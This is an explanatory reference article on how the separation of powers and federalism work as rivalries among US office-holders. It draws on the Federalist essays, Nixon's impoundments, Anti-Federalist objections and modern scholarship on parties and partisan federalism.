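# Separation of powers and federalism as rivalry among office-holders

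## What the two divisions of power are, and what a check needs in order to work

The United States divides public power twice. The separation of powers divides the national government among Congress, which makes the laws and approves spending; the president and the agencies under him, who carry out the laws; and federal judges, who decide cases. Federalism divides power between the national government and the fifty states, each of which has its own legislature, governor, courts and police. An office-holder is anyone whose post in one of these bodies carries public power, such as a president, legislator, judge, governor, state attorney general or agency head. A check is a power that lets one office-holder or body block, expose, punish or undo what another does.

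The theory of separated powers is younger than the practice. In *The Separation of Powers and the Challenge to Constitutional Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Jacob Levy describes an older ideal, the "mixed" constitution, in which king, nobles and commoners pooled their power and acted together. He credits the shift from that ideal to separation to Montesquieu, the French jurist who reinterpreted the English constitution in the mid-eighteenth century. Montesquieu wanted institutions kept apart because of an old rule of natural justice, that nobody may judge their own case. The crown prosecutes crimes and so is a party to every criminal case. If it also judged those cases, subjects could not count on staying safe by obeying the law. Levy draws two minimum demands from this history. Judges must be free of direct influence from legislators and executives, and executives must answer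 for what they do, since an independent court would be useless if a president could have opponents seized with impunity.

Checks cut across the separation that they protect. The law professor Elizabeth Magill, in *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* (2001), describes the veto, the Senate's "advice and consent" to appointments, and impeachment as departures from it. Through the veto a president takes part in making law, and through confirmation senators take part in staffing the executive. The main tools, including those of the states, are these:

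| Tool | Who holds it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Veto and override | President; Congress | The president rejects a bill; two-thirds of each chamber can enact it anyway |
| Appropriations | Congress | No money leaves the Treasury without a law that provides it |
| Confirmation | Senate | Judges and senior executive officials need the approval of a Senate majority |
| Subpoena | Committees of either chamber | A committee orders witnesses to testify or agencies to hand over documents |
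| Impeachment | House, then Senate | A House majority brings charges; two-thirds of the Senate can convict and remove |
| Judicial review | Courts | Judges refuse effect to a law or order that conflicts with the Constitution, or to an order that conflicts with a statute |
| Police | States | State and local officers do most ordinary policing and enforce state criminal law |
| Election machinery | States | State and local officials run elections; in most states the legislature draws the House districts |
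| Refusal of help | States | State officers may decline to carry out a federal program |
| Lawsuits | States | State attorneys general sue federal agencies in federal court |

Several of these tools depend on someone else's cooperation. A committee that wants to punish a witness for ignoring a subpoena can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the Justice Department answers to the president. Judges have no force of their own to carry out their rulings. The states' right to refuse help is more secure, because the Supreme Court held in Printz v. United States (1997) that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on handgun buyers. The federal government can still send its own agents or attach conditions to its grants, so a state's refusal may slow a federal policy without stopping it.

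A federal-state conflict occurs when a state uses its courts, officers, money or laws against the national government, or the national government uses its own against a state. A state can also use its powers to help the president's party keep control of Congress, as Florida did before the 2026 elections. Its Republican legislature redrew House districts to hamper Democratic candidates, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), but Democrats won at least three of the redrawn districts.

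### Unified and divided government

The founders hoped for a national government without parties, but parties soon formed. They proved useful in the early House for organizing its work and, in the words of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Party Divisions of the House of Representatives, 1789 to Present*, "bridging the separation of powers". Government is unified when one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and divided otherwise.

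New presidents usually start with unified government and soon lose it. Sixteen of the 21 presidents since Theodore Roosevelt began that way, according to Pew Research Center's *Single-party control in Washington is common* (2021), but only eight of the 27 Congresses after Lyndon Johnson's presidency were unified. With the two Congresses since that count, one divided and one unified, the total is nine of 29.

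Republicans have held the presidency, the House and the Senate since January 2025. In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) gives them a Senate majority of 56 to 44 and a gain of 42 House seats at the time of its count. Government will therefore be divided when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Democrats' majorities will be large enough for some checks but not others. Their committees will gain subpoena power, according to Gulf News' *Can Democrats actually stop Trump?* (2026), and their senators will be able to block judges and cabinet nominees. A House majority is enough to impeach, and party leaders have not ruled that out, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* (2026). To override a veto or remove an official, they would need 67 votes in a full Senate, 11 more than they have. Donald Trump told an interviewer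 before the vote that he would "become Mr. Veto" if he lost Congress, and added that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

When control of Congress changes in January, its subpoena power and control of federal spending pass to people with a different reason to use them, but no power moves from one office to another.

### Four conditions

Possession of a tool is thus only part of what a check needs. A check works when four conditions hold together:

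1. Someone learns of the abuse.
2. That person, or somebody they can alert, has a motive to act.
3. Whoever has the motive also has the legal means.
4. Nobody buys that person off with a deal.

The list was made for this reference to organize the evidence, and no court applies it. Failure at any one point defeats the check. For example, an inspector may find fraud but have no one to report it to who cares. A senator in the minority may know the facts and badly want to act, but be unable to issue a subpoena.

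The motive for a check can come from branch rivalry, in which officials defend the power of the body they serve in, whatever their party. James Madison's defense of the constitutional design relied on this rivalry. The motive can also come from party rivalry, in which officials oppose one another because they belong to different parties, or from a simpler aim, such as a governor's wish to recover money the state has lost.

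The condition about deals guards against collusion, in which officials who are supposed to watch one another make an agreement that harms the public, which is not a party to it. Magill sees "little chance that they would collude" to gather power into a few hands, because the officials who share government authority answer to different constituencies and work in different ways. Her argument gives more reason to doubt a grand conspiracy than a small trade. Two officials who want different things are well placed to trade, and the trade can hurt outsiders without concentrating power.

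### Nixon's impoundments and the Act of 1974

Impoundment is a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Thomas Jefferson told Congress in 1803 that he had not spent $50,000 meant for gunboats because peace on the Mississippi had removed the urgency. For most of the next century and a half, such savings were small and caused little conflict. Richard Nixon went much further after the 1972 elections. *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, Allen Schick's 1976 report for the research staff of Congress, cites estimates that Nixon withheld more than $18 billion, double what his administration admitted. He held back half of the money that Congress had authorized for water treatment plants, halted subsidized housing programs, and marked rural electrification and emergency farm loans for cuts or closure.

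Nixon's administration defended the cuts by citing prudent management of the economy and the legal limit on federal debt. According to Tax Policy Center's *What is the history of the federal budget process?*, Nixon also argued that Congress had no process for controlling the budget. He had a point, and Congress in effect conceded it in 1974 by creating budget committees and the Congressional Budget Office. The economic argument fits the cuts less well, since defense lost only routine reserves while dozens of domestic programs had deep reductions.

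Congress learned of the withholding late and in pieces. In 1971 Senator Hubert Humphrey complained that the administration had frozen more than $10 billion without telling the public or Congress what it had frozen. The next year Congress passed a law requiring the president to report each impoundment promptly, with the amount, the dates and the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025). Even then, the official total remained far from outside estimates. States and cities that expected grants, however, could tell without a report that the money had not come.

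Members of Congress had both partisan and institutional motives to resist Nixon's impoundments. Democrats controlled both chambers, and Nixon was a Republican. Members of both parties also had an institutional grievance, because a president who can decline to spend can undo any appropriation he dislikes. Sponsors of the 1974 law argued that the budget statute of 1921 had already given presidents too much power at Congress's expense, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Budget Act of 1974*. The final votes of 401 to 6 in the House and 75 to 0 in the Senate are weaker evidence of branch rivalry than they look, because the package also reformed the budget process. When the House voted separately in December 1973 on whether to strike the impoundment rules, they survived by only 221 to 186. Because the opposition controlled Congress and the Watergate scandal was weakening the president, the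 case cannot show how much of the resistance came from members' interest in their office and how much from party.

At first, no statute limited how long a president could withhold funds, so those who had lost money sued program by program. They brought dozens of suits in 1973 and 1974 and won most of them. An appeals court ruled for Missouri's highway commission, holding that the executive could not withhold highway money for purposes unrelated to highways. Pennsylvania won a ruling on housing programs in a federal district court, but an appeals court reversed it the following year. New York City's suit over water treatment money reached the Supreme Court, which held unanimously in 1975 that Congress had not granted "the seemingly limitless power to withhold funds". In nearly all these cases the judges relied on the wording of the particular statute and left open whether the Constitution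 gives a president any power to impound funds.

The Impoundment Control Act, which Nixon signed on July 12, 1974, set a general procedure for withholding funds. A president who wants to cancel spending must send Congress a message proposing a "rescission". He may then hold the money for 45 days of continuous session, a count that leaves out long recesses, and must release it unless both chambers have passed a bill agreeing to the cut. The Act let a delay in spending, or "deferral", stand unless one chamber voted against it. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, now named the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviews every message, reports any withholding that the president has concealed or mislabeled, and may sue to have the money released.

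Gerald Ford was the first president to use the new procedure, because Nixon resigned before his administration had sent any message under it. In fiscal 1975 Ford proposed 87 rescissions worth $2.73 billion. Congress approved 39 of them, worth $391 million, or less than 15 percent of the total. The median approved cut was under $3 million, and the median rejected cut was $14 million. Schick concluded that members accepted routine savings but refused to give the president a "second chance" at policies they had just voted down. Detection of unreported withholdings also improved. The Comptroller General found two that together came to more than $1.1 billion.

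Earlier presidents had often avoided such fights by coming to terms with Congress. Franklin Roosevelt generally consulted congressional leaders when he curtailed public works during the Second World War, and Johnson did the same before deferring billions of dollars during the Vietnam War. These may have been sensible compromises, but the people who would have gained from the spending had no part in them, and telling compromise from collusion means asking what those people lost. Nixon claimed authority to act alone, so he offered his opponents little in exchange for their silence. Bargaining within Congress nearly defeated the reform. The Senate wanted an impoundment to lapse unless both chambers approved it, the House wanted it to stand unless one chamber objected, and in 1973 the negotiators gave up after a single meeting. A year later they agreed to apply a version of the Senate's rule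 to rescissions and the House's rule to deferrals.

Parts of the settlement have since weakened. GAO (1978) judged the basic framework sound, though it was assessing a law that had given its own head new powers. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a one-chamber veto in an immigration statute, and in 1987 an appeals court applied that reasoning to deferrals. Congress then dropped the one-chamber veto and limited deferrals to narrow managerial purposes. The Comptroller General's power to sue remains largely untested because the parties agreed to end the one early suit, in 1975, once the agency resumed use of the funds. If a president proposes a rescission late in the fiscal year, the money can expire before the 45 days run out. In November 2018 the White House budget office argued that the Act sets no limit on how late in the year a president may do this, but GAO concluded the next month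 that the Act forbids withholding money past its expiry. The broader claim that presidents have an inherent power to impound funds, which the advocacy group Protect Democracy rejects, returned in the spending disputes of 2025 and 2026.

Artificial intelligence could alter each of the four conditions. An AI system that searches payment records might expose a withheld grant within days, but if the agency and its auditor rely on the same system, both could miss it. Officials could use AI to learn which of their voters had lost money and to draft a lawsuit that a small city could not otherwise afford. But they could also use it to find a settlement that both sides prefer to a dispute and that leaves someone else worse off.

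## The case that rival office-holders protect the public

Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) was the American founders' principal source for the theory of separated powers, according to the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances*. Montesquieu had a reason for keeping each pair of powers apart, besides the old rule against judging one's own case. A ruler or assembly that both makes and carries out the laws may write oppressive laws to apply them oppressively. A judge who can also legislate has arbitrary control over life and liberty, because he can change the rule to fit the case. A judge with executive power can behave "with all the violence of an oppressor". James Madison quoted these passages to American readers in 1788. They explain why different people should hold different powers but not what would stop one person from taking another's,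 a question Madison took up.

He did so in *The Federalist*, a series of essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published in New York City under the name Publius between October 1787 and May 1788, while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution. *An Introduction to The Federalist* (2023), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, describes the essays as political documents meant to convince New Yorkers. The three men were advocates and chose examples to win a vote. The argument about the branches fills Nos. 47 to 51, which appeared within eight days in early 1788. Hamilton also claimed to have written Nos. 50 and 51, but most scholars credit Madison.

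### Why written limits fail

Opponents complained that the Constitution mixed powers it should have kept apart. In *The Federalist 47*, Madison accepted the principle behind the complaint. He called the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if the people holding them were numerous and elected. But he denied that the principle forbids every mixture. Montesquieu's model was the British constitution, under which the king could veto laws and appointed the judges, and one house of Parliament tried impeachments. Madison concluded that Montesquieu meant only that whoever holds the *whole* power of one department must not also hold the whole power of another. He also examined eleven state constitutions and found none that kept the departments completely apart. Virginia's declared them separate and distinct, yet its legislature chose the governor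 and filled all the principal offices.

This rule concerns who legally holds a power. If a president and a majority of Congress privately agree to act together, each still holds only its own powers, so they satisfy the rule even though a single plan directs both. The argument therefore needs another safeguard against collusion.

Madison went on to argue in *The Federalist 48* that some mixture of powers is also necessary, because each department needs some control over the others to defend itself. Most of the state constitutions had relied on written boundaries, which he called "parchment barriers", and he cited two states where these had failed. In Virginia, according to its former governor Thomas Jefferson, the legislature had decided cases that belonged to the courts and had habitually directed the executive. Judges and executive officers were unlikely to object because they depended on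 the legislators for their livelihoods. "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one," Jefferson wrote. In Pennsylvania, an official review in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had violated the right to a jury trial, changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed, and passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to read.

Two states are a small sample, and in both the legislature was the chief offender. Madison expected that pattern to hold because legislative power has vague limits, which let legislators hide a seizure of power inside complicated measures, and because legislators control the money everyone else depends on. He thought executive power was so much narrower that any attempt to exceed it would "immediately betray" itself. Richard Nixon's impoundments did not fit that expectation, since Congress learned of them late and in pieces.

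Jefferson had proposed letting the people judge breaches of the constitution. Under his draft constitution for Virginia, any two of the three branches could call a convention to correct one if two-thirds of the members of each agreed. Madison, in *The Federalist 49*, noticed that the plan fails when branches combine. If the legislature is the offender, the executive and the judiciary must both vote for a convention, so the legislature can block one by winning over about a third of the members of either. Madison did not dwell on this flaw, because a different voting rule might cure it. He objected mainly to the practice of appealing to the people. Frequent appeals would wear away respect for the constitution and stir up public passions. Legislators, who had friends and relations throughout the country, would also win most of these contests, and many would sit in the convention that judged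 them.

Madison argued in *The Federalist 50* that reviews at fixed intervals do no better. When the interval is short, the quarrels are still fresh. The prospect of censure in ten or twenty years will not stop an assembly that is "eagerly bent on some favorite object", and the damage may be complete before anyone reviews it. Pennsylvania had tried such a review in 1783 and 1784, through a Council of Censors that was to ask whether the branches had kept within their limits. Fourteen of its members had sat in the state assembly, and several had served in the executive whose conduct they were judging. The council split into two parties, and the same members opposed each other on one unrelated question after another. As far as Madison knew, its rulings changed nothing, and in one instance the legislature rejected the council's reading of the constitution and prevailed.

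### Making ambition counteract ambition

If neither constitutional text nor voters can keep officials within their assigned powers, officials must restrain one another. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison began with appointments. He argued that each department should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this principle would require the people to choose legislators, the president and judges through entirely separate channels. Madison allowed an exception for judges because their work requires special qualifications, which popular election may not identify, and because their permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

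Pay matters for the same reason. If legislators could cut the salary of a president or judge who displeased them, his independence would be "merely nominal".

An independent official can resist the other departments but may not want to. Madison therefore wanted those who run each department to have both the constitutional means and the "personal motives" to fight off the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and he proposed tying an official's own interest to the rights of the office. Suppose a president begins to fill senior posts without asking the Senate. Even a senator who cares nothing for constitutional principle loses the chance to question nominees, win concessions and please supporters at home. She resists to protect her own importance, and in doing so protects the public without being asked. In this account, elections remain the "primary" control on government,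 and rivalry among officials is a backup for when elections fail.

Office-holders' desire to keep their own power protects the public only when an abuse also takes power from another official. A president who uses his lawful powers cruelly takes nothing from any senator's office. Ambition also doesn't stop members of Congress from giving away a power when using it would bring them blame.

Madison also recognized that the departments were not equally strong. To weaken the legislature, he would divide it into two chambers with different methods of election and as little connection as possible. To strengthen the president, he considered an absolute veto, but he worried that a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested instead "some qualified connection" between the president and the Senate, so that senators would support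 the president's rights without neglecting those of their own chamber. His design therefore allies the president with the Senate, though the two are supposed to watch each other. Madison does not explain in the essay how to tell when such an alliance has become collusion.

### The states as a second set of rivals

Madison argued that federalism and the separation of powers together give the people a "double security". The people divide the power they give up between two levels of government, and each level divides its share among separate departments. The levels control each other, and each also controls itself.

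Hamilton had explained how this might work in *The Federalist 28*, which defends the national government's power to raise an army. If rulers seize power in a country with only one government, the citizens have nobody to organize them and must take up arms "without concert, without system". In a federation, the national and state governments will each stand ready to check the other, "power being almost always the rival of power", and the people can decide the contest by choosing a side. Hamilton also relied on state legislatures to discover the danger. Their members have better information than ordinary citizens, are harder to fool, and can readily write to their counterparts in other states.

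In *The Federalist 46*, Madison described why the states would resist federal encroachment and how they could do it. He expected citizens to feel closer to their state governments, which handled their everyday concerns and offered more jobs. He also expected members of Congress to bring local loyalties with them, which would make them reluctant to invade the rights of the states. If they tried anyway, citizens could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, governors could openly disapprove, and state legislatures could add legal obstacles. Several neighboring states acting together could create obstructions that the federal government "would hardly be willing to encounter". If the threat were general, all the states would plan a joint response and, as a last resort, use force. Madison calculated that the country could support a standing army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, which would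 face a militia of nearly half a million.

That military arithmetic is long out of date, but states can still use the milder forms of resistance. Since the Printz ruling, the Supreme Court has protected one of these, the refusal to help. Madison admitted, however, that a state could use the same means to obstruct even a "warrantable" federal measure if it was unpopular there.

He also assumed that an ambitious federal encroachment would alarm every state. That is plausible if Congress tries to take a power away from all the states, but much less so if a federal measure harms some states and pleases the officials who run the others.

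### How hard it is to conspire

Rivals can also reach agreements with each other. Madison's best-known remark on how hard this is concerns citizens rather than officials. In *The Federalist 10*, he defined a faction as a group of citizens united by a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the community's lasting good, and he worried most about factions that form a majority. He argued that a large republic is safer from them because it contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share an oppressive aim. People who do share one will also find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. He added that where people know their purpose is unjust or dishonorable, "communication is always checked by distrust", and the distrust grows with the number of people who must agree.

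An example that is not in the essay shows how strong this effect could be. If each participant in a secret plan independently has a 5 percent chance of revealing it, a plan between two people stays secret about 90 percent of the time. The chance falls to about 18 percent for a plan that needs 33 people, a majority of the 65 members of the first House of Representatives.

Collusion among officials can require the agreement of very few people. A committee chair who agrees not to investigate an agency may need to make that deal only with the agency's head. Madison recognized the danger of small groups in Federalist No. 10, where he wrote that even a small republic needs enough representatives to guard against "the cabals of a few".

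Being in a group can also make people bolder. In No. 49 Madison wrote that human reason is timid alone and gains confidence in company. In No. 48 he blamed some of the Pennsylvania executive's violations on its being a council, whose members took courage from one another and escaped individual responsibility. These remarks fit with No. 10 if distrust restrains people who know they are doing wrong and must hide it. People who think their bargain is normal politics have little to hide, so a larger group may only make them bolder.

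Publius discussed officials directly in *The Federalist 55*, which most scholars also attribute to Madison. Critics had said that 65 representatives were too few to trust with so much power. Publius answered that voters would not keep choosing traitors every two years and that the state legislatures would detect or defeat any plot. He then asked how a president or the Senate could corrupt the House. Their salaries were too small to fund bribes, and their private fortunes were no danger. That left appointments to office, but the Constitution bars members of Congress from taking any civil post that was created, or whose pay was raised, during their term, so only ordinary vacancies could be offered. He thought it improbable in any case that officials who owed their places to such different sources, and who all answered to the public, would join in so "mercenary and perfidious" a combination.

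His historical evidence was the Congress that had run the Revolutionary War. It was smaller than the new House would be, the voters had not elected it directly, and it always met in secret, yet there had not been even a rumor that it betrayed the country. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because secrecy would also have hidden a betrayal.

Federalist No. 10 and No. 55 make fairly specific assumptions about bargaining costs, meaning the difficulty of finding a deal, trusting the other side with private information, writing the terms and enforcing them. No. 10 assumes that the parties know they are doing wrong, that each fears exposure by the others, and that this fear grows with their number. No. 55 assumes that officials have to buy one another with money or jobs, which are scarce, and that outsiders are watching. Neither essay discusses how conspirators would find a mutually profitable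 deal or what would make them keep their promises, which are the questions that formal models of collusion address. Both also overlook trades of policy, which politicians can offer more easily than money or jobs. A president who signs a senator's favorite bill in return for her silence about an abuse has paid no bribe and created no office, and he may not even feel that he has done anything dishonorable.

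### The Anti-Federalist objection

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed ratification, raised the problem before the first *Federalist* essay appeared. Between October 1787 and April 1788 Philadelphia newspapers printed eighteen essays signed "Centinel", which contemporaries attributed to George Bryan, a judge of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court. *Centinel I* responded to a treatise in which John Adams recommended three balancing powers. Centinel argued that such a balance needs three equal orders, each with real weight in society, and with interests so distinct that no two would ever unite to destroy the third. He knew of no government that had achieved this. Even in England, which had a hereditary nobility with interests of its own, the balance existed "but in name". America had no such orders, he wrote, and differences in talent and industry would soon upset any balance built there.

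Centinel also doubted that quarrels among officials who care only for private interest and ambition would produce the public good. He thought divided power would confuse voters, who never follow government closely. When something went wrong, some would blame the Senate and others the House, and they might punish nobody. He preferred a single legislature like Pennsylvania's, with short terms, compulsory rotation out of office and delays to prevent hasty laws. Under such a system, he argued, voters with a grievance "cannot mistake the authors" and can remove them at the next election.

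Centinel also predicted that the president and Senate would combine. Senators would share the president's power over appointments, and their influence would be the best guarantee of his re-election. He would therefore become either the head of a small clique of aristocratic senators or its "minion", and could use his pardons to protect people who had committed treason at the Senate's urging. A hostile reader would see Madison's "qualified connection" this way.

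The Federalists had to answer other critics besides Centinel. The editors of one edition of Madison's *Federalist no. 10* suggest that Madison may have been replying to an essay signed "Brutus" when he attacked the traditional belief that a free republic must be small. Centinel also held that belief, partly because he thought a local government was closer to events and better informed.

Five days after Centinel's essay, a writer who signed himself "A Federalist" mocked him for charging the members of the Constitutional Convention with a conspiracy against liberty, and for implying that George Washington and Benjamin Franklin were not of sound mind when they supported the plan. Madison gave a more serious answer in *Federalist* Nos. 48 and 50, though he did not name Centinel there. Pennsylvania had the simple government that Centinel admired, and its legislature had repeatedly broken the state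 constitution. One of the rules it broke required public bills to be printed in advance, the kind of delay that Centinel relied on to prevent surprises. Bryan had been a member of the Council of Censors, which failed to correct these violations.

This is a good reply to Centinel's remedy, but it only partly answers his complaint about blame. Madison himself had attributed the Pennsylvania council's misconduct partly to its members' lack of individual responsibility. A stronger defense is that rivalry can inform inattentive voters, because each branch has a reason to expose the other's faults. But that defense works only while the branches remain rivals. If they collude, both benefit from the voters' confusion, and the blurred responsibility that Centinel feared helps to conceal the collusion that he also feared.

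### What the argument needs

Madison's case depends on officials identifying with their office strongly enough to defend it, but his own evidence raises a doubt about this. The members of Pennsylvania's Council of Censors had held posts in different branches, yet they voted by party. Madison did not think that parties would disappear, or even that they should, since he thought a state without them would be either in a panic or no longer free. But No. 51, which appeared the day after he described the council, does not explain why a legislator would be more loyal to Congress than to a party. Critics who believe that parties do the real checking start from this omission.

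Officials need the means to resist each other as well as the motive. In No. 51 Madison wanted each department's defenses to match the danger of attack, and he expected the attack to come from the legislature. The president's veto was one defense against it. But when the president takes power, the veto protects him, because Congress must override it to take the power back by law. He can keep the power with the support of just over a third of either chamber. Madison had already pointed out a similar flaw in Jefferson's plan, under which an offender could escape by winning over about a third of a single branch.

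Finally, for rivalry to protect the public, officials must find it hard to combine against the public but easy to combine in its defense. Hamilton and Madison expected state legislatures to exchange warnings and agree on joint plans readily, and they expected mistrust to keep plotters from acting. Both can be true as long as resisters can work in the open and plotters cannot. A governor who organizes opposition to a federal seizure of power gains from publicity, whereas two officials who trade away someone else's rights need secrecy and must trust each other. The protection shrinks whenever private deals become easier to make and keep but remain as hard to expose.

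## The case that parties, not offices, do the checking

In a newspaper essay of January 1792, less than four years after he wrote *The Federalist 51*, Madison treated parties as unavoidable and proposed to limit the harm they do by "making one party a check on the other". He did not say how this would affect the rivalry between branches. Two law professors, Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, took up that question in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2006. They argued that soon after the founding, political competition came to be between parties instead of branches, but judges and scholars kept reasoning from No. 51.

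### Why party outweighs office

Madison wanted to tie each official's interest to the rights of the office, but Levinson and Pildes doubted that the Constitution does this. Members of Congress want to win re-election and see their policies become law, and a more powerful Congress helps them only a little with either. A year earlier, Levinson had complained that courts wrongly treat governments themselves as "self-interested political actors with empire-building ambitions".

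Parties tie careers together across branches. Voters see the same label beside the president's name and the representative's, so a party loses seats in Congress when its president is unpopular. Officials of one party also tend to want the same laws and judges. If a president fills senior posts without asking the Senate, a senator of his party who resists is defending a power she shares with 99 colleagues. The resulting scandal would hurt the party whose majority lets her chair a committee, and she might face an opponent in the next primary. A senator of the other party can benefit from resisting, and she may do so even if she doesn't care about the Senate's role.

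This effect is stronger when the parties are more united. For much of the twentieth century, conservative Southern Democrats often had more in common with conservative Republicans than with Northern Democrats. In *Partisan Federalism* (2014), the law professor Jessica Bulman-Pozen describes how that changed, particularly after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, as conservative Southerners moved to the Republican Party and liberal Northerners to the Democrats. Party now also shapes which policies people support. In a 2003 experiment that she cites, liberal Democrats supported a harsh welfare program when told that Democrats favored it, and conservative Republicans supported a generous one when told that Republicans did.

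### Two systems under one Constitution

Levinson and Pildes argued that when parties are this cohesive, the United States in effect has two systems of separated powers. Under divided government, the branches compete much as Madison hoped, though for reasons he did not give. Under unified government, the president and the majority in Congress cooperate, rather like a prime minister and a parliamentary majority.

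New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* makes the case more bluntly, calling the separation of powers "a dead letter" under unified government. Its evidence is a list of famous confrontations that took place when different parties controlled Congress and the White House: Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into spying by the CIA and FBI, the Iran-Contra hearings, and the impeachments of Andrew Johnson and Bill Clinton. The two later impeachments of Donald Trump, both by a Democratic House, also fit the pattern. But a list of famous cases leaves out the quiet ones, so counts of investigations across many Congresses are a better test. The Church Committee also fits the theory less well than it seems to, because its Democratic majority exposed abuses committed under John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson as well as under Republicans.

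The argument also bears on how judges decide cases about presidential power. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to stop a strike. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has approved what he is doing. That rule makes sense if Congress is acting as a rival, but approval from a Congress that the president's party controls may show only that the party agrees with its leader. Jackson himself wrote that "party loyalties and interests, sometimes more binding than law," extend a president's control into other branches. Those loyalties were not enough for Truman, who invited Congress to act but got no authority for the seizure, even though Democrats controlled both chambers.

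### Powers for the opposition

Under unified government, office-holders lose their motive to check each other, so Levinson and Pildes looked for ways to restore it. Their best-known proposal would give the party out of power some of the oversight tools that the majority now controls, such as the power to open investigations and compel evidence. They also favored protecting the civil service from party control and changing election rules to make parties less uniform.

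Germany's constitution already contains a right of this kind. A quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can force the chamber to set up a committee of inquiry. A 1928 American statute provides a much weaker version, requiring agencies to give information to any seven members of the House oversight committee or any five members of its Senate counterpart. House Democrats sued under it in 2017 for records about Trump's lease on a government building in Washington. An appeals court let the suit proceed, but the members later dropped it. In 2023 the Supreme Court set the ruling aside without deciding whether members can sue under the statute.

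If the law gave such a right to investigate to whichever party is in the minority, then from January 2027 it would go to Republicans, who would be investigating a government led by their own president. The right would have to belong to members who oppose the president, and legislators would have to write a workable definition of who those members are. Partisan investigators also have reason to allege abuse whether or not any took place, and voters who know this may discount true reports along with false ones.

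The law professor David Fontana (2009) takes the idea further by arguing for "government in opposition" rules, which give the losers of an election a share in governing. He thinks these rules restrain a winner with authoritarian aims and prepare the losers to govern responsibly when their turn comes. He also discusses the dangers that sharing power could produce stalemate and that it could help a party that wants to destroy democracy, as in Weimar Germany.

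### How the party out of power governs from the states

In the American system, a party that loses nationally can still govern states. Bulman-Pozen notes that judges praise states for checking the federal government but seldom explain why state officials would want to, even though many welcome federal money and rules. She argues that states resist mostly when a different party runs the national government. At the end of 2013, when Barack Obama was president, Republicans held the governorship and legislature in 23 states and Democrats held both in 13.

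An older explanation, from the legal historian Larry Kramer, also relied on parties, but he thought they led national politicians to respect the states. Because parties were loosely organized, national politicians depended on state politicians for their election. Bulman-Pozen accepts that party ties make national and state officials cooperate when they belong to the same party, but adds that the same ties make them fight when they belong to different ones.

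The fights take several forms, including lawsuits claiming that Washington has invaded the states' authority. After Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 with only Democratic votes, Republican officials representing 27 states argued that it violated state sovereignty, and Democratic officials representing 13 states defended it. The parties largely switched positions over the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. Massachusetts, under Democrats, complained of an intrusion on state sovereignty, while fifteen states, nearly all with Republican governors, defended the national definition of marriage. This reversal suggests that Republican opposition to the Affordable Care Act did not simply reflect a belief in states' rights.

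States can also enact policies that their governing party cannot pass in Washington. George W. Bush barred federal money for research on new lines of embryonic stem cells in 2001 and later vetoed a bill to allow the funding. Between 2004 and 2008 eight states passed laws to encourage or fund the research, and California alone authorized $3 billion. California also set limits on greenhouse gases from cars, for which it needed a waiver from the federal Environmental Protection Agency. The agency refused in 2008, and House Democrats investigated the decision for five months. The agency granted the waiver in 2009, after Obama took office. Sixteen other states had announced that they would adopt California's limits. Twelve had Democratic legislatures, but three had Republican ones, so party explains much of the alignment but not all of it.

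Bulman-Pozen thinks federalism offers the opposition more than the separation of powers does, because a party that runs a state can put a rival policy into effect and let the country see the results, while a minority in Congress can at best block a policy.

The third method is to resist from inside federal programs. Congress relies on states to run much of what it creates, including health insurance for the poor and most pollution control. Bulman-Pozen (2014), in *From Sovereignty and Process to Administration and Politics*, calls the states "co-administrators and co-legislatures" of these programs. In *Uncooperative Federalism* (2009), she and the law professor Heather Gerken described the power this gives states, which resembles that of a servant whom the master cannot easily replace. Sometimes a state resists with permission, as Wisconsin did when it used federal waivers to rebuild its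 welfare program in the 1990s. Sometimes a statute leaves room for a state to differ, as the Clean Air Act does for California. Sometimes officials refuse, as states and cities did over parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that followed the attacks of September 2001. The Printz ruling forbids Congress to conscript state officers. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken concluded that if states gain influence by doing federal work, a rule that keeps them out of it may reduce their power to dissent.

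Bulman-Pozen's *Federalism as a Safeguard of the Separation of Powers* (2012) connected the two divisions of power. Congress writes broad statutes, and presidents use the vagueness to enlarge their own authority. A state that helps run a federal program can insist that its reading of the statute is more faithful than the president's, which forces the president's officials to defend theirs. The state can then turn to judges or members of Congress for support. A governor with no interest in Congress as an institution may therefore end up defending what Congress enacted.

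States divided by party over federal power as early as 1798, when the Federalist Party, which controlled Congress and the presidency, made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government. Virginia and Kentucky passed resolutions declaring the law unconstitutional and urged other states to join them. Madison secretly wrote Virginia's, and Thomas Jefferson, then vice president, secretly wrote Kentucky's. In Federalist No. 46 Madison had expected a serious federal encroachment to alarm every state, but the states that Federalists governed took the national government's side.

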